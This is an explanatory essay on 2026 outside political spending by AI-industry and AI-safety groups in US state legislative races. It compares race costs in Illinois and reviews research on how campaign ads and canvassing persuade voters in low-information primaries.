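# Cheap outside spending in state legislative races and the size of majorities for AI safety bills

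## What are these races, and who spends in them over AI rules?

In recent years, American state legislatures have done more than Congress to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026, technology companies, their executives and their critics spent tens of millions of dollars on state legislative elections and on primaries for open seats in Congress. These sums are small compared with the cost of a big Senate campaign, but a few million dollars in a single state legislative district can exceed everything the candidates themselves spend. A legislator who votes for an AI safety bill may face that money at the next election. If enough legislators back the bill, defeating them would cost an opponent more than stopping it is worth. How many is enough depends on what a race costs, how often the money changes who wins, how the new member votes, and how much stopping the bill is worth to the opponent.

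### Outside spending and low-salience races

Federal law and most states cap what a donor may give to a candidate's campaign. The caps don't apply to outside spending, which is money a group spends to help or harm a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. Election lawyers call it an independent expenditure. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) recounts how corporations and very rich individuals have become a major source of this money since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. The Center is a nonprofit that wants to overturn that legal framework. Outside spending usually goes through a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on it but may not give to candidates. Many states have committees that work the same way, and the press calls them super PACs too. Super PACs must name their donors, but nonprofits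 organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code need not, so critics call their election spending "dark money."

By law, the candidate who benefits from outside spending has no say in it. Sara Hernandez, a Democrat who ran for the California Senate in 2026 with millions of dollars of outside support, posted a video explaining, "If it's not from me, I didn't approve it" (Los Angeles Times, *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to the Capitol*, 2026).

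Outside groups favor certain races, such as those for open seats, where the current holder is not running again and no candidate has the sitting member's familiar name and record of favors to the district. California legislators must leave after twelve years, so seats there open predictably. Assemblymember Sharon Quirk-Silva reached that limit in 2026, which opened Assembly District 67, a seat covering parts of Los Angeles and Orange counties. By May, the race to replace her had become one of the most expensive on the June ballot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billionaires and Big Tech fuel an influx of cash* (2026).

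Many districts also lean so far toward one party that its nominee always wins in November. The real choice is made in the primary, the earlier election that picks the nominee, where fewer people vote. California is unusual in putting all candidates for a legislative seat on one primary ballot, whatever their party, and sending the top two to November. In a heavily Democratic district both finalists may be Democrats, so an outside group can help the one it prefers in both elections without asking Democratic voters to back a Republican. In KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026), political analysts said that tech-funded super PACs mostly won this way, by boosting Democrats in safe districts.

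Such contests tend to get little news coverage, and most voters know little about the candidates. A legislative race sits far down the ballot, below governor and senator. When the rivals share a party, party labels don't help voters choose, and in an open seat neither rival has a record in that office to judge. A voter may hear of the candidates only through mailers and video ads, so whoever pays for those chooses which issues the voter hears about. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the industry, had collected more than 175 ads from AI super PACs by August 2026, and its researchers found that most did not discuss AI. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that finding and also notes that enough spending can make a race widely known. In one New York congressional primary, the money turned a crowded local contest into national news and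 raised the profile of the candidate under attack.

### How a state bill becomes law

In every state except Nebraska, which has a single chamber, a bill must pass both chambers in the same form and then go to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Passage normally takes a majority in each chamber. California requires a majority of all seats (41 of 80 in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate), so missing a vote has the same effect as voting no. Legislatures can override a veto, usually with a larger majority, which is two-thirds in California and New York. An opponent therefore needs to succeed at only one stage to stop a bill, and can choose the chamber where the fewest changed votes would defeat it. Elections still matter after a bill passes, because a later legislature can weaken or repeal the law.

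Three state measures come up repeatedly in the debate over AI political spending, and all three apply to developers of the largest and most capable models. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires those developers to publish safety plans and report serious safety incidents to the state. California's SB 53 requires them to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents, and it protects employee whistleblowers. Illinois's SB 315 has similar disclosure requirements.

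### Leading the Future and Meta

Totals for AI money in the 2026 elections vary widely, mostly because they count different things. As of late September, the Campaign Legal Center had counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies and the people behind them to super PACs and nonprofits. In late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal filings to put primary spending by the two largest networks at $50.7 million. For state races, the Tech Oversight Project had counted more than $20 million by August, most of it from Meta and Google. Adding these totals together would count some dollars two or three times, because the same money passes from donor to committee to affiliate before it is spent on advertisements.

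Leading the Future, the best-known spender, started in August 2025 on the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. As Sledge describes the model, a group builds a very large fund, uses it to punish candidates who want regulation, and supports friendly or potentially friendly ones in both parties. The punishment is targeting, which means spending to defeat a particular legislator because of their position on a bill.

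*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes a main super PAC that funds Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. A nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue ads. According to *Democratic primacy of 2028* (Libnanews, 2026), which cites the super PAC's federal filing through October 14, the super PAC had raised about $76 million and paid out $52 million, including $47 million to other committees. It had bought no election advertising in its own name. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

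Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments at the start of the election cycle. It spent at least $54 million, according to a November 7 Bloomberg story that NDTV Profit ran as *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Some of the promised money never arrived. In *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, Stan (2026) reported on October 1 that Brockman had told OpenAI staff he had no plans to make a second $25 million gift. In mid-October, the investor Ron Conway said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

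The network says it wants one national framework for AI in place of separate state rules, and it works mainly in federal races. By August it had also endorsed 18 state legislative candidates, all Republicans, in eight states. State legislators can also face its spending when they seek higher office. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress in 2026.

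The network's support does not guarantee how a winner will act. It spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, who then came out in favor of state AI regulations that its funders oppose. A bill's opponent who pays to replace a legislator also risks the new member voting for the bill anyway.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds several committees for state elections. In September 2025 it put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, and that year it gave another $20 million to Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Freeman (2026), in *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*, gives both figures and notes that Meta had been warning of burdensome AI bills in California when the two committees started. By February 2026 it had added the Forge the Future Project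 for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats, with Texas and Illinois as the first targets. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* attributes the plan to concern about a patchwork of state rules. The first two committees account for the whole $65 million, so the newer two presumably drew on the same money.

Meta later took back $25 million of the $65 million. The American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million in July and August 2026, and the California committee returned $3 million in August, according to a *New York Times* report relayed on October 17 in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. The remaining $40 million is a better guide to what Meta was willing to pay for friendlier statehouses, but only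 a loose guide to the value of blocking any one bill. The money covered several states and went partly to races for other offices, including about $1.2 million for Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor of California. Meta's California committee had spent $2.6 million on the state's legislative races, supporting five Democrats, according to a *Los Angeles Times* count published on November 10.

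### Grow California and California Leads

The largest tech-funded spenders in California's legislative races were two other committees, and neither claims to be about AI. California Leads began in January 2026 as a $10 million project of Meta and Google. Grow California began with $5 million each from Chris Larsen, the chairman of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, and the venture capitalist Tim Draper. By the same count, Grow California had spent $24 million and California Leads $17 million as of November 10. Together, that was 30 percent of all independent expenditures on the state's legislative races, which implies a total of about $137 million. Nathan Click, a strategist for California Leads, promised that the committee would continue in 2028.

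Both committees back moderate Democrats over more left-leaning ones, and both say they advocate no particular issue. Larsen said he wanted to counter organized labor's influence. Shaudi Fulp, a strategist for Grow California, said the group wants legislators who are not a "rubber stamp" for tech, unions or business.

There is some reason to take the denial seriously. In October 2026 Larsen said that California should stop building data centers until it has more regulation of AI, which a donor seeking light rules would be unlikely to say. Yet his committee spent millions against Jackie Elward, an Assembly candidate who wanted moratoriums on "anything related to AI." Her AI views may have had little to do with it, since she was also the sort of progressive the group opposes elsewhere. So this is tech money, but it can't simply be counted as spending against AI rules. A moderate who wins with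 Grow California's help may vote for or against an AI safety bill, and the committee's stated aims give little basis for estimating how likely either is.

### Public First and its allies

The nonprofit Public First Action is on the other side. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, launched it in November 2025. It wants stronger oversight of AI and opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. It has ties to three super PACs: Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans; Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats; and Public First PAC, which backs both. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported on June 30 that the group had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days.

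After the election, Public First said it had spent more than $63 million on the midterms. That is hard to reconcile with Sledge's figure of $50.7 million for both networks' primary spending, because *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) found that both networks had largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections. Public First may be counting work that federal filings don't list as spending on a candidate.

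Public First Action's largest known donor is Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The limits on using Anthropic's money in elections took some months to become clear. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first gift as money for candidates. The company's announcement that day, *Anthropic is donating $20 million to Public First Action* (2026), mentioned public education and policy but no limit on election use. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* then reported that Public First could not use the gift to influence federal elections, which would have left state races open. In July, *Anthropic is donating another $20 million to Public First Action* (2026) stated more broadly that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate for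 federal, state or local office.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, it has therefore put $40 million into Public First and none into state legislative races. But a gift that pays for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million when Public First announced its $80 million, so about $60 million had come from other sources. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave $1 million. Many other donors remain unknown. Before the New York primary in June, Transformer calculated that the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors, and it found this ironic in a group that campaigns for transparency.

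Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC, launched in June 2026 to counter Leading the Future. Two Democratic operatives founded it with support from union members, AI safety researchers and some current and former OpenAI employees, and it spent $285,000 supporting Bores. Like Public First, it became known through a congressional race. In the California legislative races that drew the most tech money, the outside groups on the other side were mostly older organizations with other concerns, including the state nurses' association, an environmental group and, in District 67, two local cardrooms.

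## How much cheaper is a state legislative race than a statewide one?

On March 17, 2026, Illinois held primaries for the US Senate and the state legislature on the same ballot. Outside groups spent about $26 million on the Democratic primary for the Senate. In the state legislative primaries where they spent the most, the known totals ranged from $230,000 to a little over $700,000. By that measure, the Senate race was roughly 40 to 110 times as expensive as a legislative one. Outside spending per vote differed much less, at about $21 in the Senate race and between $13 and $24 in the legislative races.

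These figures help estimate what an outside group must spend to mount a serious effort in one race. They are fairly reliable for Illinois but don't carry over well to other states, because legislative districts differ so much in size.

### What counts as a state legislative race

New Hampshire's 1.4 million people elect 400 members to their state House, one for about every 3,400 people, so a candidate can knock on every door in the district. California has 39.5 million people and 40 state senators, so each senator represents almost a million people, while a California member of Congress represents about 760,000. A candidate for the California Senate therefore has to reach more people than a candidate for Congress, and pays for much the same mail and advertising. Texas state senators also have larger districts than the state's members of Congress. Illinois falls in between, with about 109,000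 people in a state House district, 217,000 in a state Senate district and 754,000 in a congressional district.

A national average would hide this spread, and outside spending varies just as widely. Outside groups spent roughly $137 million on California's legislative races in 2026, or about $1.4 million for each of the 100 seats on the ballot. For Illinois, Rich Miller's *Unprecedented independent expenditures in state races* (2026) reports $5.5 million between January 1 and March 13, four days before the primary. At least $1.35 million of that went to the state comptroller's race, leaving at most $4.2 million for the legislature, or under $27,000 for each of the 157 seats on the ballot. California's total covers a whole year and two elections, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but not by enough to explain a fifty-fold difference.

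Even $4.2 million was a lot by Illinois standards. Outside groups spent a little over $500,000 in total on the 2024 legislative primaries, and about half of that came from one teachers' union's effort against far-right Republicans. In 2022, when new district maps had opened many seats, the total was about $2 million. The price of a race for the same office therefore varies with who else is spending. In 2026, a sports-betting committee spent more on one state Senate primary than all outside groups combined had typically spent on several.

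A campaign also has to reach fewer people than live in the district, since few residents vote in a primary. The Democratic primary in the 12th state House district drew 18,342 votes, and the one in the 1st drew 7,356. A candidate needs even fewer votes to win when the field is crowded. La Shawn Ford, a state representative, won the nomination for an open congressional seat with 24,408 votes because twelve other Democrats divided the rest. State senator Sara Feigenholtz needed almost as many, 23,197, to beat one challenger in a district less than a third the size.

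### The statewide races

The Senate primary was expensive even without outside spending. The candidates' campaigns had spent $36.3 million by the end of March, according to their federal filings, including $28.2 million by Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's campaign and $4.1 million by Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton's. Roll Call's *Big spenders have mixed night in Illinois* put Krishnamoorthi's advertising at nearly $29 million, so almost all of his campaign's money must have gone to ads.

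Outside money made up much of the difference. *Cash on Hand*, an unofficial dashboard of campaign-finance data, lists $14.7 million in support of Stratton, nearly all of it from Illinois Future PAC. Governor JB Pritzker gave that committee $5 million, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*. The dashboard also lists $10.6 million against Stratton, including $10 million from the crypto group Fairshake, and $1.1 million in support of Representative Robin Kelly, who finished third. One committee's $197,725 is listed both against Stratton and for Kelly. If that is a single expenditure, the total is about $26.3 million.

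The total may still be a little low. The Associated Press reported that Fairshake and an affiliate spent "millions more" supporting Stratton's two main rivals. That is hard to reconcile with the figure in *90% of crypto's Illinois primary spending failed to achieve its objective*, where White counted $14.2 million from crypto super PACs across the whole state. Subtracting what they spent against Stratton and in two congressional races leaves less than $1 million for everything else.

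Stratton won with 40.4 percent to Krishnamoorthi's 32.7. An Emerson College poll in early January had shown Krishnamoorthi ahead by 31 percent to 10, with 46 percent undecided. Weigel (2026), in *Big-spending Democratic PACs see mixed results in Illinois*, judged that Pritzker's money was decisive, since Stratton was a weak fundraiser who began airing ads months after her opponent. If he is right, outside money decided the Senate race, at a cost of more than $14 million. Fairshake's $10 million failed against a larger sum on the other side, so the result shows that $10 million doesn't guarantee a win in a prominent statewide race, but not what it would do unopposed.

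Less prominent statewide offices can be far cheaper. Common Ground Collective, a committee fronted by the Chicago billionaire Michael Sacks, spent $1.35 million to help state representative Margaret Croke win the Democratic nomination for comptroller, the official who pays the state's bills. If about as many Democrats voted in that contest as in the Senate primary, that was roughly a dollar per vote cast. Croke also had Pritzker's endorsement, and Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies' *Illinois Insights Special Edition* (2026) reported only a narrow lead for her the next day, with some ballots uncounted. In a race that close, the money might have made the difference. Spending in these cheaper races can still fail. In 2022, a committee backed by the investor Ken Griffin spent about $500,000 on Republican primaries for attorney general and secretary of state and lost both.

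Statewide races usually cost more to influence than legislative ones, but the comptroller's race is cheaper than a U.S. Senate race. In a Senate race, an outside group has to compete with news coverage and with candidates who can raise millions themselves. A comptroller's race has the same number of voters but much less coverage and campaign spending. But a comptroller doesn't vote on AI bills or sign them, so an opponent of regulation gains little from the lower price.

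### The open congressional seats

Illinois also had several open US House seats, nearly all in districts where the Democratic nominee was sure to win in November. In the 2nd District, on Chicago's South Side and in its southern suburbs, outside groups spent at least $7.6 million. A group linked to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby, spent the most, nearly $4.4 million, supporting Donna Miller, a county commissioner. Fairshake spent $817,000 opposing state senator Robert Peters. Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, spent $1.43 million supporting former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Jobs and Democracy, on the other side of the AI dispute, spent about $1 million opposing Jackson, according to the Associated Press.

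Think Big spent about six times what Jackson's own campaign had spent by February 25. He lost to Miller by 40 percent to 29. A December poll had put Jackson at 24 percent and Miller at 9, with 45 percent undecided, so the group supporting Miller may plausibly have changed the outcome. Weigel suggests that voters had not forgiven Jackson for his 2013 conviction over campaign money. Both explanations could be true. Leading the Future had chosen a candidate with a large and well-known weakness, and then faced money from the other side of the AI debate.

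Melissa Bean's primary victory in the 8th District is the only one Leading the Future could claim. Think Big spent $1.14 million to help her return to Congress, but an AIPAC-linked group spent $3.9 million and a crypto committee also helped, so Think Big supplied less than a quarter of the known outside money. White notes that Bean was already leading the polls. Several candidates to her left split the vote, and she won with less than a third of it. Her nomination is therefore weak evidence that $1.1 million can buy a congressional seat.

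Spending in the 7th District was similar, but the result was the opposite. Fairshake spent $2.5 million against Ford, who had supported state bills to regulate both AI and crypto. AIPAC's super PAC spent about $5 million more, mostly for his closest rival, the city treasurer Melissa Conyears-Ervin. Ford's campaign had spent only $356,000 by late February, but he won by 3,288 votes. A January poll of 401 people had put him at 23 percent and Conyears-Ervin at 15, and they finished at 23.7 and 20.5. The outside spending may have helped her without hurting him, but the poll was too small to settle it. In the 9th District, another AIPAC-linked group spent $5.8 million to help state senator Laura Fine and attack Evanston's mayor, Daniel Biss. Biss won and Fine came third.

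### The state legislative races

Meta entered the legislative primaries through Making Our Tomorrow, its committee for supporting Democrats. The committee had spent $561,000 by March 13, mostly on two races, and about $750,000 by the end, on four state House candidates. Only Paul Kendrick won, in the 12th District, where Meta had spent $230,000. The departing incumbent had endorsed him, and he beat his nearest opponent by 24 points. He would probably have won without Meta, so the committee may not have changed any results.

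The largest spender was American Future, a committee funded by the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel, which wanted to hold down taxes on their industry. It spent about $2.6 million in ten races and won seven. Its side would have won most of those seven anyway, so its record is less of an improvement on Meta's than it looks. Four of the winners were sitting legislators: Feigenholtz, who won by 10 points; state senator Emil Jones III, who won by 38; state representative Aaron Ortiz, who won by 29; and state representative Kam Buckner. A fifth, Fran Hurley, had no opponent in her primary. The other two, Shantel Franklin and Saba Haider, won open House seats, Franklin by more than 20 points.

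Its three defeats were more expensive than the average victory. They took $1.12 million, or 43 percent of its budget, and they were the same three candidates that Meta lost with:

- Adam Braun, a former lobbyist for DraftKings, had $468,000 from American Future and $172,000 from Meta in the open 13th House District. He came fourth of five with 2,915 votes, which is almost $220 of outside money for each vote he got. Part of the betting money went on attacks on James O'Brien, who came second. If those attacks worked, they may have helped Demi Palecek, who won easily.
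- Aja Kearney had $291,000 from American Future, as well as help from Meta, in the 34th. She lost to Cleopatra Cowley, who took 59 percent and was known locally as the mother of a teenager killed in a 2013 shooting.
- Jaime Andrade, who had represented the 40th District since 2013, had $364,000 from American Future and $346,000 from Common Ground Collective, plus some of Meta's money. He lost to the community organizer Miguel Alvelo Rivera by 11 points.

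Andrade's defeat is the most useful of these cases for estimating what a race costs. He was an incumbent with more than $700,000 of outside support, and he lost to Alvelo Rivera, a challenger on his left. Part of that money paid for attacks on Alvelo Rivera for missing elections and criticizing the Democratic Party, not just for positive ads about Andrade's record. A group trying to unseat an incumbent can't assume that a similar sum would be enough either.

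As of March 13, none of the committees that Rich Miller tracked in Illinois had attacked a sitting legislator, and Meta had pledged to keep its messages positive. The Illinois primaries therefore give a decent estimate of what a race costs, but hardly any information about how much a hostile campaign raises the chance that a targeted legislator loses.

### Per seat, per vote and as a share of spending

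The table compares the races. The amounts are minimums because smaller groups also spent money, and the figures for individual legislative races go only through March 13. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Democratic primary | Known outside money | Votes cast | Outside money per vote | Outside share of all spending | Candidate with most outside help |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| US Senate | $26.3 million | 1,256,822 | $21 | 42% | Stratton (won) |
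| State comptroller | $1.35 million | — | about $1 | — | Croke (won) |
| US House, 2nd | $7.6 million | 84,296 | $91 | 72% | Miller (won) |
| US House, 7th | $7.5 million | 102,894 | $73 | 61% | Conyears-Ervin (lost) |
| US House, 8th | $5.0 million | — | — | — | Bean (won) |
| State Senate, 14th | $577,000 | 27,493 | $21 | — | Jones (won) |
| State House, 8th | $308,000 | 13,852 | $22 | — | Franklin (won) |
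| State House, 12th | $230,000 | 18,342 | $13 | — | Kendrick (won) |
| State House, 13th | $640,000 | 26,633 | $24 | — | Braun (lost) |
| State House, 34th | $291,000 | — | — | — | Kearney (lost) |
| State House, 40th | $710,000 | — | over $18 | — | Andrade (lost) |

The figure for the 40th District is based on the assumption, very probably true, that the state primary in March drew fewer votes than the 2024 general election. Ballotpedia's *Jaime Andrade* records 38,571 votes in the district in that general election.

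In these figures, outside groups spent less per seat in the legislative races than in the Senate race, but about as much per vote. They spent by far the most per vote in the open congressional primaries. The legislative races in the table are ones that attracted outside money. In most districts, outside groups spent little or nothing, so the typical legislative primary was cheaper on every measure.

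The similarity makes sense, because a letter costs the same to print and mail whether it concerns a senator or a state representative. The Democratic Lieutenant Governors Association, a party group, spent about $250,000 supporting Stratton, and its mail program reached some 120,000 targeted voters. That is about $2 a voter, or somewhat more if Illinois Future PAC, its partner in the program, shared the cost. At the same rate, mailing everyone who voted in the 12th House District would cost about $38,000. Television ads don't get cheaper in a smaller district, because a Chicago station broadcasts to dozens of legislative districts at once and a candidate in one of them pays for viewers who can't vote there. Legislative campaigns rely on mail and online ads instead.

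An outside group can spend more per voter with the same money when the electorate is small. An extra $1 million would have added 80 cents per voter in the Senate primary, $10 to $12 in the 2nd and 7th congressional districts, and between $38 and $72 in the three state House districts with known turnout. A group could match the Senate race's $21 per vote in the 12th House District for about $385,000, an amount that would have been barely noticeable in the statewide race.

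The share of all spending may matter more if voters respond to the balance between two sides. Outside groups supplied 42 percent of the known money in the Senate race and well over half in both congressional districts. The congressional percentages are somewhat too high, because they count the candidates' own spending only up to February 25. If the candidates had doubled their spending in the last three weeks, the outside share would fall to 56 percent in the 2nd District and 44 percent in the 7th. Another $1 million would have been less than 2 percent of the money in the Senate race, but 8 or 9 percent in either district.

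Candidates for the legislature report to the state and aren't covered by the federal filings, so the table gives no share for them. Some could raise a lot of money themselves; Rich Miller called O'Brien well funded. Still, the five Democrats in the 13th House District would have had to spend more than $640,000 between them to keep outside groups below half of total spending. An extra $1 million there would have exceeded all the outside money already in the race. Whether it would also have moved more votes depends on how little voters know about such candidates.

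### One vote in 118

A state legislative seat also brings less power than a statewide office. The Illinois House has 118 members and needs 60 votes to pass an ordinary bill, and the Senate has 59 members and needs 30. A group whose candidate wins one House race has influenced less than 1 percent of the seats in one chamber.

State legislative races are still cheaper than US Senate races after this adjustment. At $710,000 a seat, the highest known legislative figure in the table, 1 percent of the Illinois House would cost about $840,000. One percent of the 100-member US Senate is a single seat, and outside groups spent $26 million on one. The two chambers do different work, though, since only the Senate writes national law.

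For someone trying to stop a state bill, the closer comparison is with the governor's race, because the governor can veto the bill alone. That race has statewide prices, but it is only one race. In Illinois, even a governor willing to veto the bill might not be enough. The legislature can override a veto with three-fifths of each chamber, which is 71 votes in the House and 36 in the Senate. Democrats won 84 and 45 seats in November, so a bill supported by nearly the whole party could survive a veto.

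An opponent who tries to defeat a bill seat by seat has to spend on several cheap races instead of one expensive one. How many races depends on how many members support the bill beyond the 60 it needs. If Meta's $230,000 did elect Kendrick, and if he votes as the company would like, a bill that had 80 supporters in the House now has 79, still 19 more than it needs.

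## Why would a dollar move more votes where voters know little?

An extra $1 million pays for far more mail per voter in a legislative primary than in a US Senate race, but that only helps an outside group if the mail changes votes. The effect on defeat, or *d*, is how much a serious outside campaign raises the chance that the targeted candidate loses. There are several reasons to expect *d* to be larger where voters know little, though nobody has measured it directly in a state legislative primary.

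### Weak opinions are easier to change

Suppose a voter rates politicians from 0 to 100 and gives both her US senator and her state representative a 60. She has 19 pieces of information about the senator but only one about the representative. She then receives an attack mailer about each of them, and each mailer on its own would justify a rating of 20.

If she considers every piece of information equally reliable, her rating under Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence) is their average. With *n* earlier pieces of information, one new message moves her rating by 1/(*n* + 1) of the distance between her old rating and the message. The senator's rating falls by a twentieth of the 40-point distance, from 60 to 58, while the representative's falls by half of it, from 60 to 40. If she rates both of their opponents at 50, she still votes for the senator but not for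 the representative.

Voters know much less about candidates for lower offices. In two national surveys, almost everyone could rate the presidential candidates, but between 20 and 40 percent could not rate candidates for the US House or Senate. In a third survey, 47 percent could not place their US House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share of Americans who could name their governor fell from 87 percent in 1947 to 66 percent in 2007. State legislators get less news coverage than any of these officials, and most Americans cannot name the ones who represent them.

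Voters who don't know their legislator are unlikely to know how that legislator voted. The political scientist Steven Rogers examined 30 roll-call votes in 11 states and found that voters rewarded or punished legislators for only four of them. A vote for an AI safety bill will therefore probably neither help nor hurt a legislator much by itself. It can endanger the legislator's seat if someone pays for a campaign to defeat them over it, and the ads don't have to mention the bill. A legislator also can't count on the bill's popularity for protection unless someone pays to tell voters about it.

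The best evidence that advertising works better in obscure races comes from television. Campaigns buy more ads where they expect to do well, so simply comparing places with many and few ads is misleading. Political scientists avoid this problem by comparing neighboring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. The counties resemble each other and vote for the same offices, but their residents see different numbers of ads.

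In general elections between 2000 and 2018, airing 100 more ads than the opponent over the last two months added about 0.02 percentage points to a presidential candidate's vote share. The same advantage added 0.04 to 0.06 points in US Senate races, 0.08 to 0.09 in US House races, 0.19 to 0.26 in state attorney general races, and about 0.35 in state treasurer races, up to 19 times the presidential figure. All of these candidates had party labels next to their names, so the lack of a label can't explain the difference.

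The ads seem to have worked by informing people. Airing 100 more ads reduced the share of survey respondents who couldn't place the candidates ideologically, and the reduction was about 16 times larger for House candidates than for presidential ones. The ads had no consistent effect on which party's voters turned out.

The total effects were still small. Going from an extreme disadvantage in advertising to an extreme advantage added about 1.5 points in a treasurer's race, compared with 0.5 points in a presidential one. That could decide a close race but few others.

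The data also contain no state legislative races, so extrapolating to them is risky. The same research estimated the cost of an additional vote at about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a governor's race. At $125 a vote, the $640,000 that outside groups spent supporting Adam Braun in his Illinois House primary should have brought him more than 5,000 votes. He got fewer than 3,000 in total.

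### A primary has no party label to guide the choice

In a general election, a voter who knows nothing about two candidates can still vote for her party's nominee. To change her vote, a mailer would have to persuade her to abandon her party, and few mailers contain anything important enough to do that. In a primary the candidates share a party, so the same mailer could change her vote more easily.

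Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, tested this idea by pooling 40 earlier field experiments and adding nine of their own. In a field experiment, a real campaign contacts some voters and not others, usually at random, and researchers compare how the two groups vote. Their best estimate is that mail, phone calls and visits in general elections persuade about one voter for every 800 contacted, which is effectively zero, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. The pattern held at every level of government and in both close and lopsided races.

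They did find effects in ballot measures and primaries, where party labels don't help voters choose. Campaign contact moved votes on ballot measures by an average of 3.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 5.0. The average for primaries was higher, at 4.5 points, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4, so the data are compatible with no effect.

That average for primaries needs careful handling, because it combines seven very different estimates from five studies. The appendix by Kalla and Broockman shows where they came from:

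- In an open race for county commissioner, the candidate's own visits raised her support by 42 points among the people she reached. Her volunteers' calls and visits raised it by about 18. All three estimates are very imprecise.
- Mail in an open congressional primary in 1974 had an estimated effect of 8.8 points, with a standard error of 7.8.
- Mail and calls in Pennsylvania's 2002 primary for governor, on which the two sides spent nearly $30 million, had an effect of 2.3 points, with a standard error of 3.8.
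- Mail for a member of Congress who was expected to win his primary easily had an effect of 1.4 points, with a standard error of only 0.4.
- Automated calls for a state Supreme Court justice had an effect of 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.6.

A standard error measures how far chance alone might have moved an estimate, so an estimate less than about two standard errors from zero could easily be a fluke. The two precise estimates are the smallest, and an average that weights all seven strictly by precision comes to about 1.2 points. The evidence could therefore support a persuasion effect in primaries of 1 point or 4, depending on how much weight small studies get. None of the seven estimates comes from a state legislative primary.

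Kalla and Broockman's own fieldwork with a canvassing organization supports the higher figure. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, an open race, canvassers spoke to voters six weeks before the election. A week later, those voters were 11 points more likely to support the group's candidate. In the final week of the campaign the estimate was still 9 points, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance.

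A 2016 experiment in North Carolina allows a more direct comparison. Canvassers left the same voters literature about the governor's race, which had party labels, and a state Supreme Court race, which didn't. The literature raised support by the equivalent of about 9 points in the court race and 3.5 in the governor's race, but only the court race estimate was clearly distinguishable from zero. Voters also knew less about the judges than about the governor, so the missing label may not explain the whole difference.

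All this makes the primary a better place than the general election for an opponent of AI regulation to threaten a sitting legislator. Kalla and Broockman infer the same about interest groups in general. An opponent who waits until November in a safe district has to persuade voters to elect the other party, except in a top-two system like California's.

### Few voters, few other messages and little news

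Low turnout reduces the number of voters a campaign has to persuade. Moving 5 percent of the vote in the 2026 Democratic primary for US Senate in Illinois would have meant persuading about 63,000 people, compared with about 900 in the 12th state House district. This lowers the price of a race, but it doesn't make individual voters easier to persuade. If anything, people who vote in obscure primaries follow politics more closely than those who stay home, so their opinions may be firmer.

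A group can also try to change who votes. Kalla and Broockman's partner organization raised turnout among the people it canvassed in North Carolina by nearly 2 percentage points in the 2016 general election. If canvassing had the same effect in a primary where 20 percent of a candidate's supporters normally vote, it would increase that candidate's votes by about 10 percent, compared with about 3 percent where 70 percent normally vote.

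The first dollars spent in a race might also move the most votes. The voter in the earlier example lowered her rating of the state representative from 60 to 40 after one mailer. A second identical mailer would lower it to 33, and a third to 30. If so, an outside group would gain the most votes per dollar in a race where nobody else has spent much.

The evidence for saturation is weaker than one might expect. In the television data, each additional ad had about the same effect as the one before, except at very high volumes. Saturation also doesn't easily explain why canvassing failed in general elections, because only about a quarter of voters in one of Kalla and Broockman's surveys recalled a personal visit from any campaign.

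Low-spending races may differ from prominent ones in how lopsided they can become. Both sides in a prominent race tend to buy similar amounts of advertising, so neither gets much of an advantage, but a group can easily outspend everyone else in a legislative primary. The voter who has lowered her representative's rating to 40 would raise it back to 60 after one equally credible message that justified a rating of 100. Without that message, the attack keeps its full effect. The advantage disappears when another group responds, and the race then becomes more expensive.

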